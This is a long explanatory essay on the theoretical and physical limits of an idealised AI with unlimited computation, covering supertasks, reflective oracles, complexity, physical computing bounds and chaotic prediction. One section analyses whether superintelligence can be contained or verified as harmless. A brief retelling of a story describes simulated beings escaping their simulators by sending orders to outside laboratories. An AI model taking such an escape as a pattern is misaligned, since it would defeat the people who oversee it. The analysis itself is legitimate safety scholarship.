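In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl described a machine that keeps speeding up. If its first step takes 1 second, its second 1/2, its third 1/4 and so on, it completes infinitely many steps in 2 seconds.

Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) explains how such a machine could settle the halting problem for ordinary programs. The machine starts with a 0 in the first square of its memory and simulates the program. If the program halts, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. If the square still holds a 0 when the time is up, the program never halts. The machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture this way in two seconds.

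An ordinary computer delivers its result after its last step, but a machine that performs infinitely many steps in a finite time has no last step. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) observes that such a machine is "done" only in the sense that the time has passed.

*Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009) notes that an accelerating machine that uses only a finite amount of memory on each input computes nothing that an ordinary computer could not. For example, a machine with 10 bits of memory in total can be in only 1,024 different states. If it takes 1,024 steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. An ordinary computer can detect the repetition and so determine that the machine will never halt. Finney's genie therefore had to supply infinite memory as well as infinite speed.

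The philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp with a switch that someone presses at ever shorter intervals. If the presses follow the timing of the machine's steps, the lamp comes on after 1 second, goes off after 1.5, comes on again after 1.75 and so on. This description determines the lamp's state at every moment before two seconds have passed, but not whether it is on or off at the end.

*Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2008) gives a program with the same defect. It looks for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. The program searches the numbers in blocks of 100. Before each block it writes a 0 in the output square, and it changes this to a 1 if it finds a pair. If there are only finitely many pairs, the square eventually stays at 0. If there are infinitely many, the square keeps changing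 and has no final value, so a reader who finds a 0 at the end cannot safely conclude anything. A designer could add a warning light for such cases, but Potgieter objects that this simply stipulates that the machine contains a solution to the halting problem, which makes its acceleration unnecessary.

He also proves that these machines cannot solve a halting problem of their own. He counts an accelerating machine as giving an answer only if its output settles down. Suppose one such machine, a new Checker, could determine whether any accelerating machine's output settles. A new Contrary could follow Checker's work as it runs, switching its own output between 0 and 1 whenever Checker's current verdict is "settles" and keeping it at 0 whenever the verdict is "never settles". Given its own description, Contrary would again do the opposite of Checker's final verdict.

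Ord and Kieu avoid the problem by using a different definition. Their accelerating machine can change its output square only once, and it counts as finished when an outside clock reaches the time limit. Every such machine finishes, so asking whether one will is trivial. As a result, one machine can't use another's answer as a step in its own calculation, because by the time the answer arrives, its own time has run out too. Ord and Kieu list seven properties that no consistent class of machines can combine, including accepting descriptions of its own members as input and feeding one calculation into another. The infinite machines they examine avoid contradiction because each lacks at least one of the seven. Infinite machines can therefore be consistent, but one that works like an ordinary computer, only faster, may be impossible.

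### As large as you like, or infinite

"Unlimited computation" can coherently mean that there is always a bigger and faster finite computer. Any program that finishes takes a finite number of steps, so for any deadline, some computer is big and fast enough to run it in time.

Unlimited computation can also mean a single machine that carries out infinitely many steps, or all its steps in no time. Describing such a machine requires rules beyond saying that its computation is unlimited. If a frictionless AI switches a lamp on and then off in zero time, the lamp is on and off at the same moment. A rule that only the last step counts would resolve this case, but it would not work for infinitely many steps because there is no last step.

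Mathematicians can add the missing rule. In one model, the infinite time Turing machine, a square that changes forever shows a 1 at the end of the machine's infinite run. Under this rule, the twin-prime program shows a 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and a 0 if there are not. Ord and Kieu note that the rule could just as well make such a square show a 0. The same program would then show a 0 in both cases, and the programmer would have to rewrite it.

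A less arbitrary approach is to require that an unbounded algorithm be, roughly, a limit of bounded ones. A researcher who used unbounded analysis proposed this in reply to a critic of the method, who had complained that reasoning about hypercomputers would mostly produce paradoxes, which often arise when someone passes to infinity too early in an argument. Finding the best value of a function and finding a proof if one exists both meet the requirement, because a large enough finite computer can get as close as anyone likes. Thomson's lamp does not, because its successive states do not approach anything.

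The researcher's condition still allows some things that no program can compute. A computer can run a program and guess "never halts" until the program halts, then change its guess. For any program, the guess changes at most once and is eventually right, so the answer to the halting problem is a limit of bounded computations. But nobody can tell in general when the guess has become final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls such a quantity limit-computable. Being estimable is a stricter condition, which requires that a program can approximate the quantity to any accuracy chosen beforehand. Solomonoff's prior is limit-computable but not estimable. Approximations to it, and so to AIXI, may improve forever without anyone knowing how large the remaining error is. The researcher's condition keeps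 an argument coherent, but applying the conclusion to a real system also requires knowing the size of that error.

### Two frictionless agents

Another difficulty arises with two unlimited AIs. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose in *Reflective Oracles* that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that have read each other's code.

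If each player could predict the other's move and act on the prediction, the first would show whatever the second showed, and the second would show the opposite of the first. No pair of moves satisfies both conditions. If the players tried to work out their moves by simulation, the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Even infinitely many rounds of simulation would not settle the result, because the first player's best move would keep switching between heads and tails, as Thomson's lamp switches between on and off.

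Even a program with a device that solves the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore's explanation that a machine may be able to predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

Reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that Meulemans and colleagues gave to their embedded agents, avoid contradiction by answering some questions at random. A program asks the oracle whether some program, perhaps itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer either way if it equals p.

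Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answered yes 60 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 only 40 per cent of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and either answer is allowed.

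In matching pennies, the oracle similarly leads each AI to show heads with a probability of one half. Each knows the other's probabilities exactly, cannot tell which side the coin will show, and wins half the games. A person who tossed a fair coin out of sight would also win half the games against either of them, so here unlimited computation gives no advantage over an opponent who needs almost none. (An ordinary program that chose its moves by a fixed rule would lose every time to a frictionless AI that had read its code.)

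Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also prove that every equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. If two vans meet on a wide road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and the oracle determines which one the AIs follow. Unlimited computation isn't enough to select an equilibrium, because the AIs must also all consult the same oracle. It is hard to see why AIs built separately by different people would do so.

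Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as are some strategies that learn to play well. A player using one of these strategies need not know the rules at first, or even that there are other players. As the game goes on, the probability that its strategy is close to the best reply approaches 1. But as with guesses about halting, there is no general way to know in advance how long the strategy's approximations will take to become accurate.

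### Wolpert's limits on prediction

The problem in matching pennies is an example of a more general one. In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) considers any device that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe that contains it. The device may be a computer used to predict, an instrument used to observe or a memory used to recall.

For every such device, there is a question it cannot be sure of answering correctly, such as "Will your answer be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. Wolpert turns this into a question about the future of a deterministic universe by asking whether tomorrow's state will be one of those that follow from the device having answered no. The result holds however long the device has to compute, and even if its programmer has already stored the correct answer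 in its memory. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it covers hypercomputers.

Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other if any set-up of one can occur together with any set-up of the other. One device can infer another only if one of its set-ups guarantees that their answers match and another guarantees that they differ. If two devices could infer each other, the first could be set up to agree with the second while the second was set up to disagree with the first, as in the game of matching pennies. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different. Wolpert also proves, without requiring that every pair of set-ups be possible, that no two devices can fully emulate each other. To fully emulate a device is to infer what it would conclude from every possible set-up.

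Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the theorem to Laplace's demon and concludes that even a universe that worked like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted its future. The theorem does not apply to Armstrong's demon, which is outside the universe, until it advises the agent inside. Once people in the universe can read and act on the demon's answer, that answer is part of what the demon has to predict.

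These limits rule out knowing everything, but an AI can be dangerous without knowing everything. Wolpert notes that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually care about particular questions, and for each question there is a device that can answer it. His theorems do not prevent an AI from predicting next week's electricity demand or finding a flaw in a bank's software. They matter most where a prediction can change what it predicts, or where another capable predictor is trying to defeat it.

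### Hard problems for finite machines

A finite machine runs into difficulty long before these paradoxes matter. Suppose a depot has 300 parcels and each can go in either of two vans. There are 2^300 ways to load them, or about 2 × 10^90. A frictionless AI would check them all at once, but a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years, and each extra parcel would double the time.

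Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube. For 300 parcels, the cube is only 27 million. The class NP contains problems where a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Suppose the depot has many rules of the form "parcel 4 goes in the first van, or parcel 17 in the second, or parcel 202 in the first". Checking a loading plan against the rules is easy, but finding a plan that obeys them all may not be. This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

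A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. There are about 3 × 10^614 ways to order 300 parcels, but a computer can sort them alphabetically with about 2,200 comparisons. If each of the depot's rules mentioned only two parcels, a fast method would find a valid plan or show that there was none, even though there would still be 2^300 possible plans.

Worst-case hardness also does not show that typical problems are hard. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, every fast method fails on some sets of rules, but those sets may be rare or unlike anything a depot would use. Engineers routinely solve problems of this kind with many thousands of choices, because real problems tend to have a structure that a program can exploit. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, although finding shortest routes is also hard in the worst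 case. A route that is 1 per cent too long is usually much easier to find, and a dispatcher may be content with it. A phone can play ordinary chess better than any human, even though chess generalised to boards of every size provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

Some problems do seem to be hard in almost every case. Encryption systems use random keys so that an attacker will almost never meet an easy case, although the security of most such systems rests on unproven assumptions. A frictionless AI could break these systems by trying every key. It could not break a one-time pad, which uses a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. For each possible message of that length, some key decodes the text to that message, so trying every key reveals nothing about which one the sender wrote.

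Complexity theory therefore supports neither a general claim that superintelligence is impossible nor the assumption that a powerful AI will find the best plan.

### Deciding whether a program will do harm

One well-known argument applies the halting problem to AI safety. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program could, for every AI and input, block the AI if it would harm people and let it run otherwise, even if someone had defined harm perfectly.

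The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a program that first runs some other program on some input, in isolation, and then carries out an instruction to harm humans. It reaches the harmful instruction only if the other program halts. A checker that could always decide whether this combination was harmful would therefore also decide whether the other program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible for arbitrary programs. They published the argument in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, and it received a lot of press attention. In the abstract of that version, they argue that "total containment" is impossible.

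The theorem is correct but has little to do with superintelligence, because the same construction would work in the software of a delivery van. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, shows that no general checker can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Its standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, uses the same construction with an arbitrary behaviour in place of harm. The theorem also rules out a general checker for whether programs calculate wages correctly, but people still write and check payroll programs.

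The argument also assumes that the checker is an ordinary computer. An accelerating machine could decide whether any ordinary program halts, so this construction would not work against it. The problem would return only if the machine had to check other accelerating machines.

The proof rules out only a checker that is always right about every program. A checker that may answer "I can't tell", and that blocks every program it is unsure of, could stop every harmful program. In the proof's simplified world, it could refuse any program that contained the instruction to harm humans. This would sometimes block a harmless program, such as one that loops forever before it reaches the instruction. Real programs don't label their harmful instructions, so a real checker might have to block almost everything, but that would be due to the difficulty of the problem, not Turing's theorem.

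Verifying particular programs is an established branch of computer science. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the techniques work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The input is a serious practical obstacle to verification. The point about language is weaker, because people have proved many individual programs correct in languages that can also express undecidable ones. Developers choose which program to build, so they do not have to approve an arbitrary one.

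Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2016 the best five-state program then known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others of the same size ever halt. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No general method could do this for programs of every size. The collaboration only had to settle the five-state programs, and even that took a great deal of work, although they are far simpler than any AI.

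Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem for them is decidable by running the machine until it halts or repeats a state. This can be impractical even for a tiny memory, because 300 bits have about 2 × 10^90 possible states. An argument that real AI systems are too complicated to check has to rely on this kind of practical difficulty, which the halting problem does not measure.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that it won't. But they doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

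In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers can still build an unlimited number of provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require the AI always to stop after a finite number of steps. The guarantee would come from the design instead of a later inspection, but it also needs a function that captures human values and preferences. If that function is incomplete, developers could prove that an AI obeys it and still face all the problems of an imperfect proxy.

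## Physical calculations of speed, memory and communication

Weyl's accelerating machine is mathematically consistent, but a real one would soon run out of energy. In quantum mechanics, a system needs more energy to change more quickly from one state to a clearly different one. If each step is such a change, the 100th requires at least a ten-thousandth of a joule. The 200th requires about 10^26 joules, about what the Sun emits in a third of a second, and the 300th requires the energy contained in the mass of nearly a billion Suns. By then slightly less than two seconds have passed, and infinitely many steps remain.

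### Energy and speed

The bound behind these figures comes from Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least

t = h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the one it started in. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. A system can swing back and forth between two states at this rate. If it has to go through a long sequence of different states, as a computer usually does, each change takes at least twice as long. Adding one joule of energy to a computer can therefore speed it up by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second, and an operation in zero time would need infinite energy.

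The bound limits changes between distinguishable states, which need not match a computer's operations one for one. Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) describes a quantum computer that starts in a superposition of many stages of its clock. As the computer runs, this superposition shifts along the clock and passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many operations the calculation contains. A million operations can then take roughly as long as the fastest possible flip of a single bit with the same energy.

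Jordan's designs do not make unlimited speed possible in practice, because their operations can keep getting faster only if the forces between the parts keep getting stronger. He also leaves open whether such a machine could cope with errors. He concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* repeats his point.

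### Memory and heat

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defends the limit on memory that carries his name. An object with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. An infinite memory would need infinite energy or infinite size.

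Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining an object being lowered into a black hole. The object's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify its exact microscopic state, becomes inaccessible from outside. The black hole's entropy increases by an amount that depends on the energy it absorbs. If the object had too much entropy for its energy and size, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

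The bound applies to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak, and physicists have argued about how to define its terms. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) reports many counterexamples to one definition of them. In an earlier example, Don Page divided a sphere into thin conducting shells, each of which could hold a photon. Adding shells gives the photon more places to be, which raises the entropy but leaves the photon's energy about the same. Bekenstein replied that the shells conduct only because they contain charged particles, and that the bound is easily satisfied when E includes the mass of those particles.

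Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, describe the claim that the Bekenstein bound limits every kind of information as folklore. They analyse messages from a sender with access to all of space to an accelerating receiver who can detect only part of it. The bound limits how many ordinary bits and quantum bits can be sent this way, but not how many zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource. It limits all three if the sender's region and energy are also limited. This last case seems to cover a computer's memory, since the same finite machine writes and reads the data.

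In the early 1960s, Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of data at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. The laws of physics at the smallest scale are reversible, so the information in an erased bit must pass into the random motion of the surroundings. Many logical operations also lose information. For instance, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the input from a 0 alone.

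In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which in principle need not release any heat. This would let an AI do unlimited computation with limited energy if its hardware never made errors. But Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that a computer that corrects an error must erase the random information describing it, which releases at least Landauer's minimum heat for each bit erased. If one step in a million goes wrong, correction takes at least 0.00002 times that minimum per step. The total grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, so an endless calculation with any fixed error rate above zero needs unlimited energy.

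### A computer made of one kilogram of anything

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated how much one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could compute if limited only by the laws of physics. By E = mc², the kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules. At the Margolus-Levitin rate for simple flips, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd estimated its memory from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy, which gives about 2 × 10^31 bits. This is about 75 billion times smaller than Bekenstein's bound.

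Nobody could build a computer from this calculation. To reach these figures, the machine must turn all its matter into energy, and its memory then looks like a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". He assumes that someone can control this plasma precisely enough to run a program on it, which he says nobody can do at present.

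The computer would also overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, removing the errors would mean passing 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd takes this as a sign that any such machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, the memory would be about 10^25 bits, and if each bit could change 10^15 times a second, the machine would perform about 10^40 operations a second without exploding. Getting data in and out would still be slow. Reading even a 10^23-bit memory once, over a connection that carried 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

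Reilly and Lloyd estimate the combined speed of all the world's electronic computers at about one zetaflop, or 10^21 operations a second. Lloyd's exploding kilogram would be about 5 × 10^29 times as fast, and his kilogram of ordinary matter about 10^19 times as fast. The true gaps are smaller, because a zetaflop counts arithmetical operations, each of which consists of many simple logical ones. Reilly and Lloyd also estimate that a modern transistor, of the generation that chipmakers call 5 nanometres, uses about 10^(−16) joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, this energy could flip a bit in 1.7 × 10^(−18) seconds. One cycle of a 1 GHz processor lasts 600 million times as long.

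The physical limits are far beyond present computers, but some searches would be impractical even for a one-kilogram computer operating at those limits. If it tested one way of loading the depot's 300 parcels with each operation, testing them all would take about 10^32 years. For problems that grow this quickly, an AI running at the physical limits would still depend on good methods, as present computers do.

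### Why a fast mind has to be small

The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, makes speed and memory compete with each other. If the parts of a machine must exchange signals within a time t, they must lie within a distance of about ct. With a memory density of ρ bits per cubic metre, the memory within reach is at most

M = (4π/3)ρ(ct)³

so cutting the time in half leaves only an eighth of the memory. The table assumes one bit per atom, or about 10^29 bits per cubic metre, which is far denser than any memory on sale.

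| Time allowed for a signal | Distance light covers | Memory within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond (10^(−9) s) | 30 cm | 10^28 bits |
| 1 picosecond (10^(−12) s) | 0.3 mm | 10^19 bits |
| 1 femtosecond (10^(−15) s) | 300 nm | 10^10 bits |
| 1 attosecond (10^(−18) s) | 0.3 nm | about 11 bits |

A machine that must receive any item from its memory within a femtosecond has less memory than an ordinary phone. If that time has to cover both the request and the reply, the memory can be only half as far away, which reduces its capacity by a factor of eight. The machine can also use more distant memory, but access takes longer.

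Packing the memory more densely does not remove the conflict. Jordan cites a gravitational limit of about 10^69 bits per square metre of a region's surface. Even at that density, the memory within reach would shrink with the square of t. He warns that distance may be less clearly defined under such conditions, so the exact formula may not hold there.

Lloyd's one-litre computer has the same problem. Each of its bits can flip about 10^19 times a second, or billions of times in the time light takes to cross the box, so distant parts of the machine must compute without current information from each other. Lloyd then imagines compressing the kilogram until it becomes a black hole with a radius of about 1.5 × 10^(−27) metres. A signal could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The number of operations per second stays the same, but the memory falls from 2 × 10^31 bits to 4 ×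 10^16. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^(−19) seconds, and it is unknown whether anyone could program one.

An engineer could therefore build a series of ever faster machines, or a series with ever more memory, but could not keep increasing both if each machine must be able to access its whole memory at every step. The frictionless AI is thus not the limiting case of any sequence of machines that physics permits, much as Norton's infinite sphere is not the limit of growing spheres. This is a more serious problem than being impossible to build. Someone can still imagine a universe in which signals travel instantly, but would then need a reason to think that conclusions about an AI there also hold in ours.

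In a planet-sized AI, the delay could be large. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel half the Earth's circumference, about 20,000 kilometres. A 1 GHz processor completes 67 million cycles in that time, and a reply takes another 67 milliseconds. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, like the one in Bostrom's example, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take almost 19 hours.

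The AI could still act as a single mind if it thought slowly. In one second, its most distant parts could exchange seven questions and answers, which is quick by human standards. It could also divide some of its work so that the parts rarely need to communicate. Sandberg's 2018 paper on the limits and consequences of faster computing, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives addition as an example. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. More processors don't help much with calculations in which each step depends on the one before, such as following three bodies as they orbit one another.

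Parts of a fast computing system spread over a large area may disagree if they cannot exchange messages in time. Sandberg applies to such systems a result from the economist Paul Krugman's theory of interstellar trade, in which prices can differ between distant places. Arguments that treat a powerful AI as one mind with one up-to-date plan for the whole planet have to allow for this disagreement. However, a million copies of an AI with the same goal and instructions could act together without waiting for messages, so the communication delay is not necessarily reassuring.

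More bandwidth would not shorten these delays, and physics limits bandwidth as well. Sandberg gives the maximum for a radio or light signal as

1.1 × 10^21 × √(A/d) × P^(3/4) bits per second

for a transmitter and a receiver that each have an area of A square metres, are d metres apart and use P watts. With one watt and one square metre, a link over 1,000 kilometres could carry about 10^18 bits a second. Sandberg thinks bandwidth could keep growing at 50 per cent a year for decades before it reached this kind of limit. Latency has almost no room to improve, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light.

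### Sensors and motors

An AI that drives a delivery van has to see the road and turn the wheels as well as compute. In Sandberg's account, a fast sensor gets a dim and noisy signal, because a sensor that receives energy at a rate I and takes f samples a second collects only I/f of energy per sample.

Suppose a million photons a second reach one pixel of the van's camera. At 100 samples a second, each sample collects about 10,000 photons, with a random variation of about 100, so the pixel measures brightness to within roughly 1 per cent. At a million samples a second, samples collect one photon on average, and more than a third collect none. At a billion, 99.9 per cent collect none. The AI can add samples to get a clear picture, but this takes as long as using a slower camera. Sandberg accepts that infinite speed would in principle make Russell's calculatively rational agent perfectly rational,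 but he calls this promise somewhat illusory and warns that fast decisions may rest on very little data.

A faster controller also spends more of its time waiting for motors. If a command travels a distance L at speed v and the response returns at the same speed, a processor running at f cycles a second waits 2Lf/v cycles. For a robot arm one metre long and a 1 GHz processor, this is only about seven cycles if the signals travel at the speed of light. But the formula leaves out the motor's own response time, which in many mechanical systems is roughly proportional to their size. If the arm needs 10 milliseconds to respond, the processor waits 10 million cycles, and a processor a thousand times as fast waits 10 billion cycles for the same movement. An arm one millimetre long might respond in 10 microseconds, which is why Sandberg expects fast computing to help small systems that receive strong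 signals more than large ones that receive weak signals.

Extra speed is most valuable when it allows a response before a deadline. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking arrives, because its signals travel faster than the seismic waves. A car's electronics have to determine whether to fire an airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. They were already fast enough in the early 1970s, and Sandberg notes that faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

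When braking a van, a very fast AI gets almost all the benefit of an infinitely fast one. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels 14 metres before braking. An AI that reacts in a microsecond travels about a hundredth of a millimetre, so reacting in zero time would save only that hundredth of a millimetre. Once braking starts, the van needs the same distance to stop in each case. Treating a very fast AI as if it thought in zero time therefore does no harm here, as long as the calculation still includes the van's braking distance.

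### How much room physics leaves

Sandberg puts the computers of 2018 about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits. He calculates that molecular components could switch about 10^15 times a second before the energy involved began to break their chemical bonds. Living cells show that matter can process information with less energy than a transistor uses. Making or breaking a strong chemical bond in a cell takes about 1.6 × 10^(−19) joules, about 1/600 of the figure Reilly and Lloyd give for a transistor's operation, although changing a bond is not the same as a step in a calculation.

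Sandberg also fitted S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to the history of computing power per dollar. The median curve implied a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude, and he put the probability of at least a 100,000-fold improvement at 95 per cent. The second figure deserves more trust than the first, because an S-curve looks almost exponential until it starts to bend, so earlier data are a poor guide to where it will level off. Lloyd calculated that computers improving at their historical rate would need another 250 years to match his one-kilogram computer, and he thought it highly unlikely that they would.

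The conflict between speed and size is the important result for critics of arguments that use a frictionless AI. No machine can be everywhere, access everything it has stored and act on it all at once. Improvements in computers do not make a conclusion more accurate if it depends on a machine that can do all three together.

Someone who fears powerful AI can accept this and reply that the limits are very high. A machine with only a millionth of the speed that Lloyd allows for a kilogram of ordinary matter would still perform about ten trillion times as many operations a second as all the computers in the world in 2025. It could fit on a desk, so the speed of light would hardly delay communication between its parts. Many of the arguments about imperfect goals require only a very strong search, which such a machine could run. The physical limits would protect people only if a dangerous plan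 needed more computation than this, and we cannot tell whether it does from calculations of operations per second.

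## Measurement and prediction in a world that runs in real time

Even with unlimited computation, how much an AI can learn depends on what it measures, and the precision of those measurements limits how far ahead it can forecast.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, and people there work out a great deal from very little data. Once a second, a star suddenly becomes brighter or dimmer, and after about a month and a half these changes form a grid of 4,194,304 bits. More grids follow at intervals of ten years, and physicists work on theories in between. They infer that the grids show objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as their equations predict.

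Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. Two frames show an object's speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. He accepts that data limit what anyone can infer, because one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But a frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7 million bits, so this limit still allows a lot to be inferred from each frame.

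The physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits are useless. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on also contains plenty of bits. The apple's fall fits many theories, including that the ground exerts a constant pull or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly attract each other, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than another apple half a metre away pulls it. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms and a cage to keep out draughts.

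By rough estimates, the webcam is far too imprecise to distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. At 30 frames a second, the distance the apple falls between frames grows by about 1.1 centimetres per frame, so a camera that resolves a millimetre can measure the acceleration to within about 10 per cent. Newton's law predicts that gravity is weaker one metre higher up, but only by three parts in ten million. To detect this, the camera would have to be hundreds of thousands of times more precise. The two theories' predictions for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion.

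titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would rate Newton's theory as probable and general relativity as fairly likely, and on that reading he is wrong. His wording requires only that the AI consider general relativity. A frictionless AI would do that before it saw any frames, because it could list every theory that a program can express. The frames would not help it choose. Suppose that general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than a constant downward pull, and that both predict the same pixels. By Solomonoff's weighting, general relativity starts out 2^100 times less probable and stays there, however long the AI thinks.

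A real AI could read about relativity in an encyclopedia, which contains the results of other people's measurements. Even the humans in the story depend on such results. After discovering that their universe is a simulation on an alien computer, they escape by reading the aliens' physics papers, sending orders to the aliens' laboratories and paying a stranger to mix the products. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

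### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster knows the starting state only to within an error δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecast is useful only while its error stays below some size Δ, it lasts for

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

and this time t is the forecast horizon.

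If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.69, or about ten days. Extending it by another ten days would require measurements a million times as precise as the original.

The speed of the computer does not appear in this formula. Unlimited computation would remove rounding errors and make δ smaller by letting an AI get the best possible estimate of the starting state from its data. The AI could also simulate the outcome from every starting state that fits the data and calculate the exact odds of each outcome. If it calculated a 31 per cent chance of rain on the delivery van in three weeks' time, more computation would not improve that forecast.

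In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit its curved edge at slightly different places and leave at slightly different angles. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

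An error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk. A camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of only about three bounces.

Heninger considers an atom's width the best precision possible in principle and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This limit is too strict, because the uncertainty principle would allow about ten million times more precision for an 80-gram steel ball. But the error grows by a factor of 5 with each bounce, so the extra precision extends the forecast by only ten bounces and hardly changes his conclusion.

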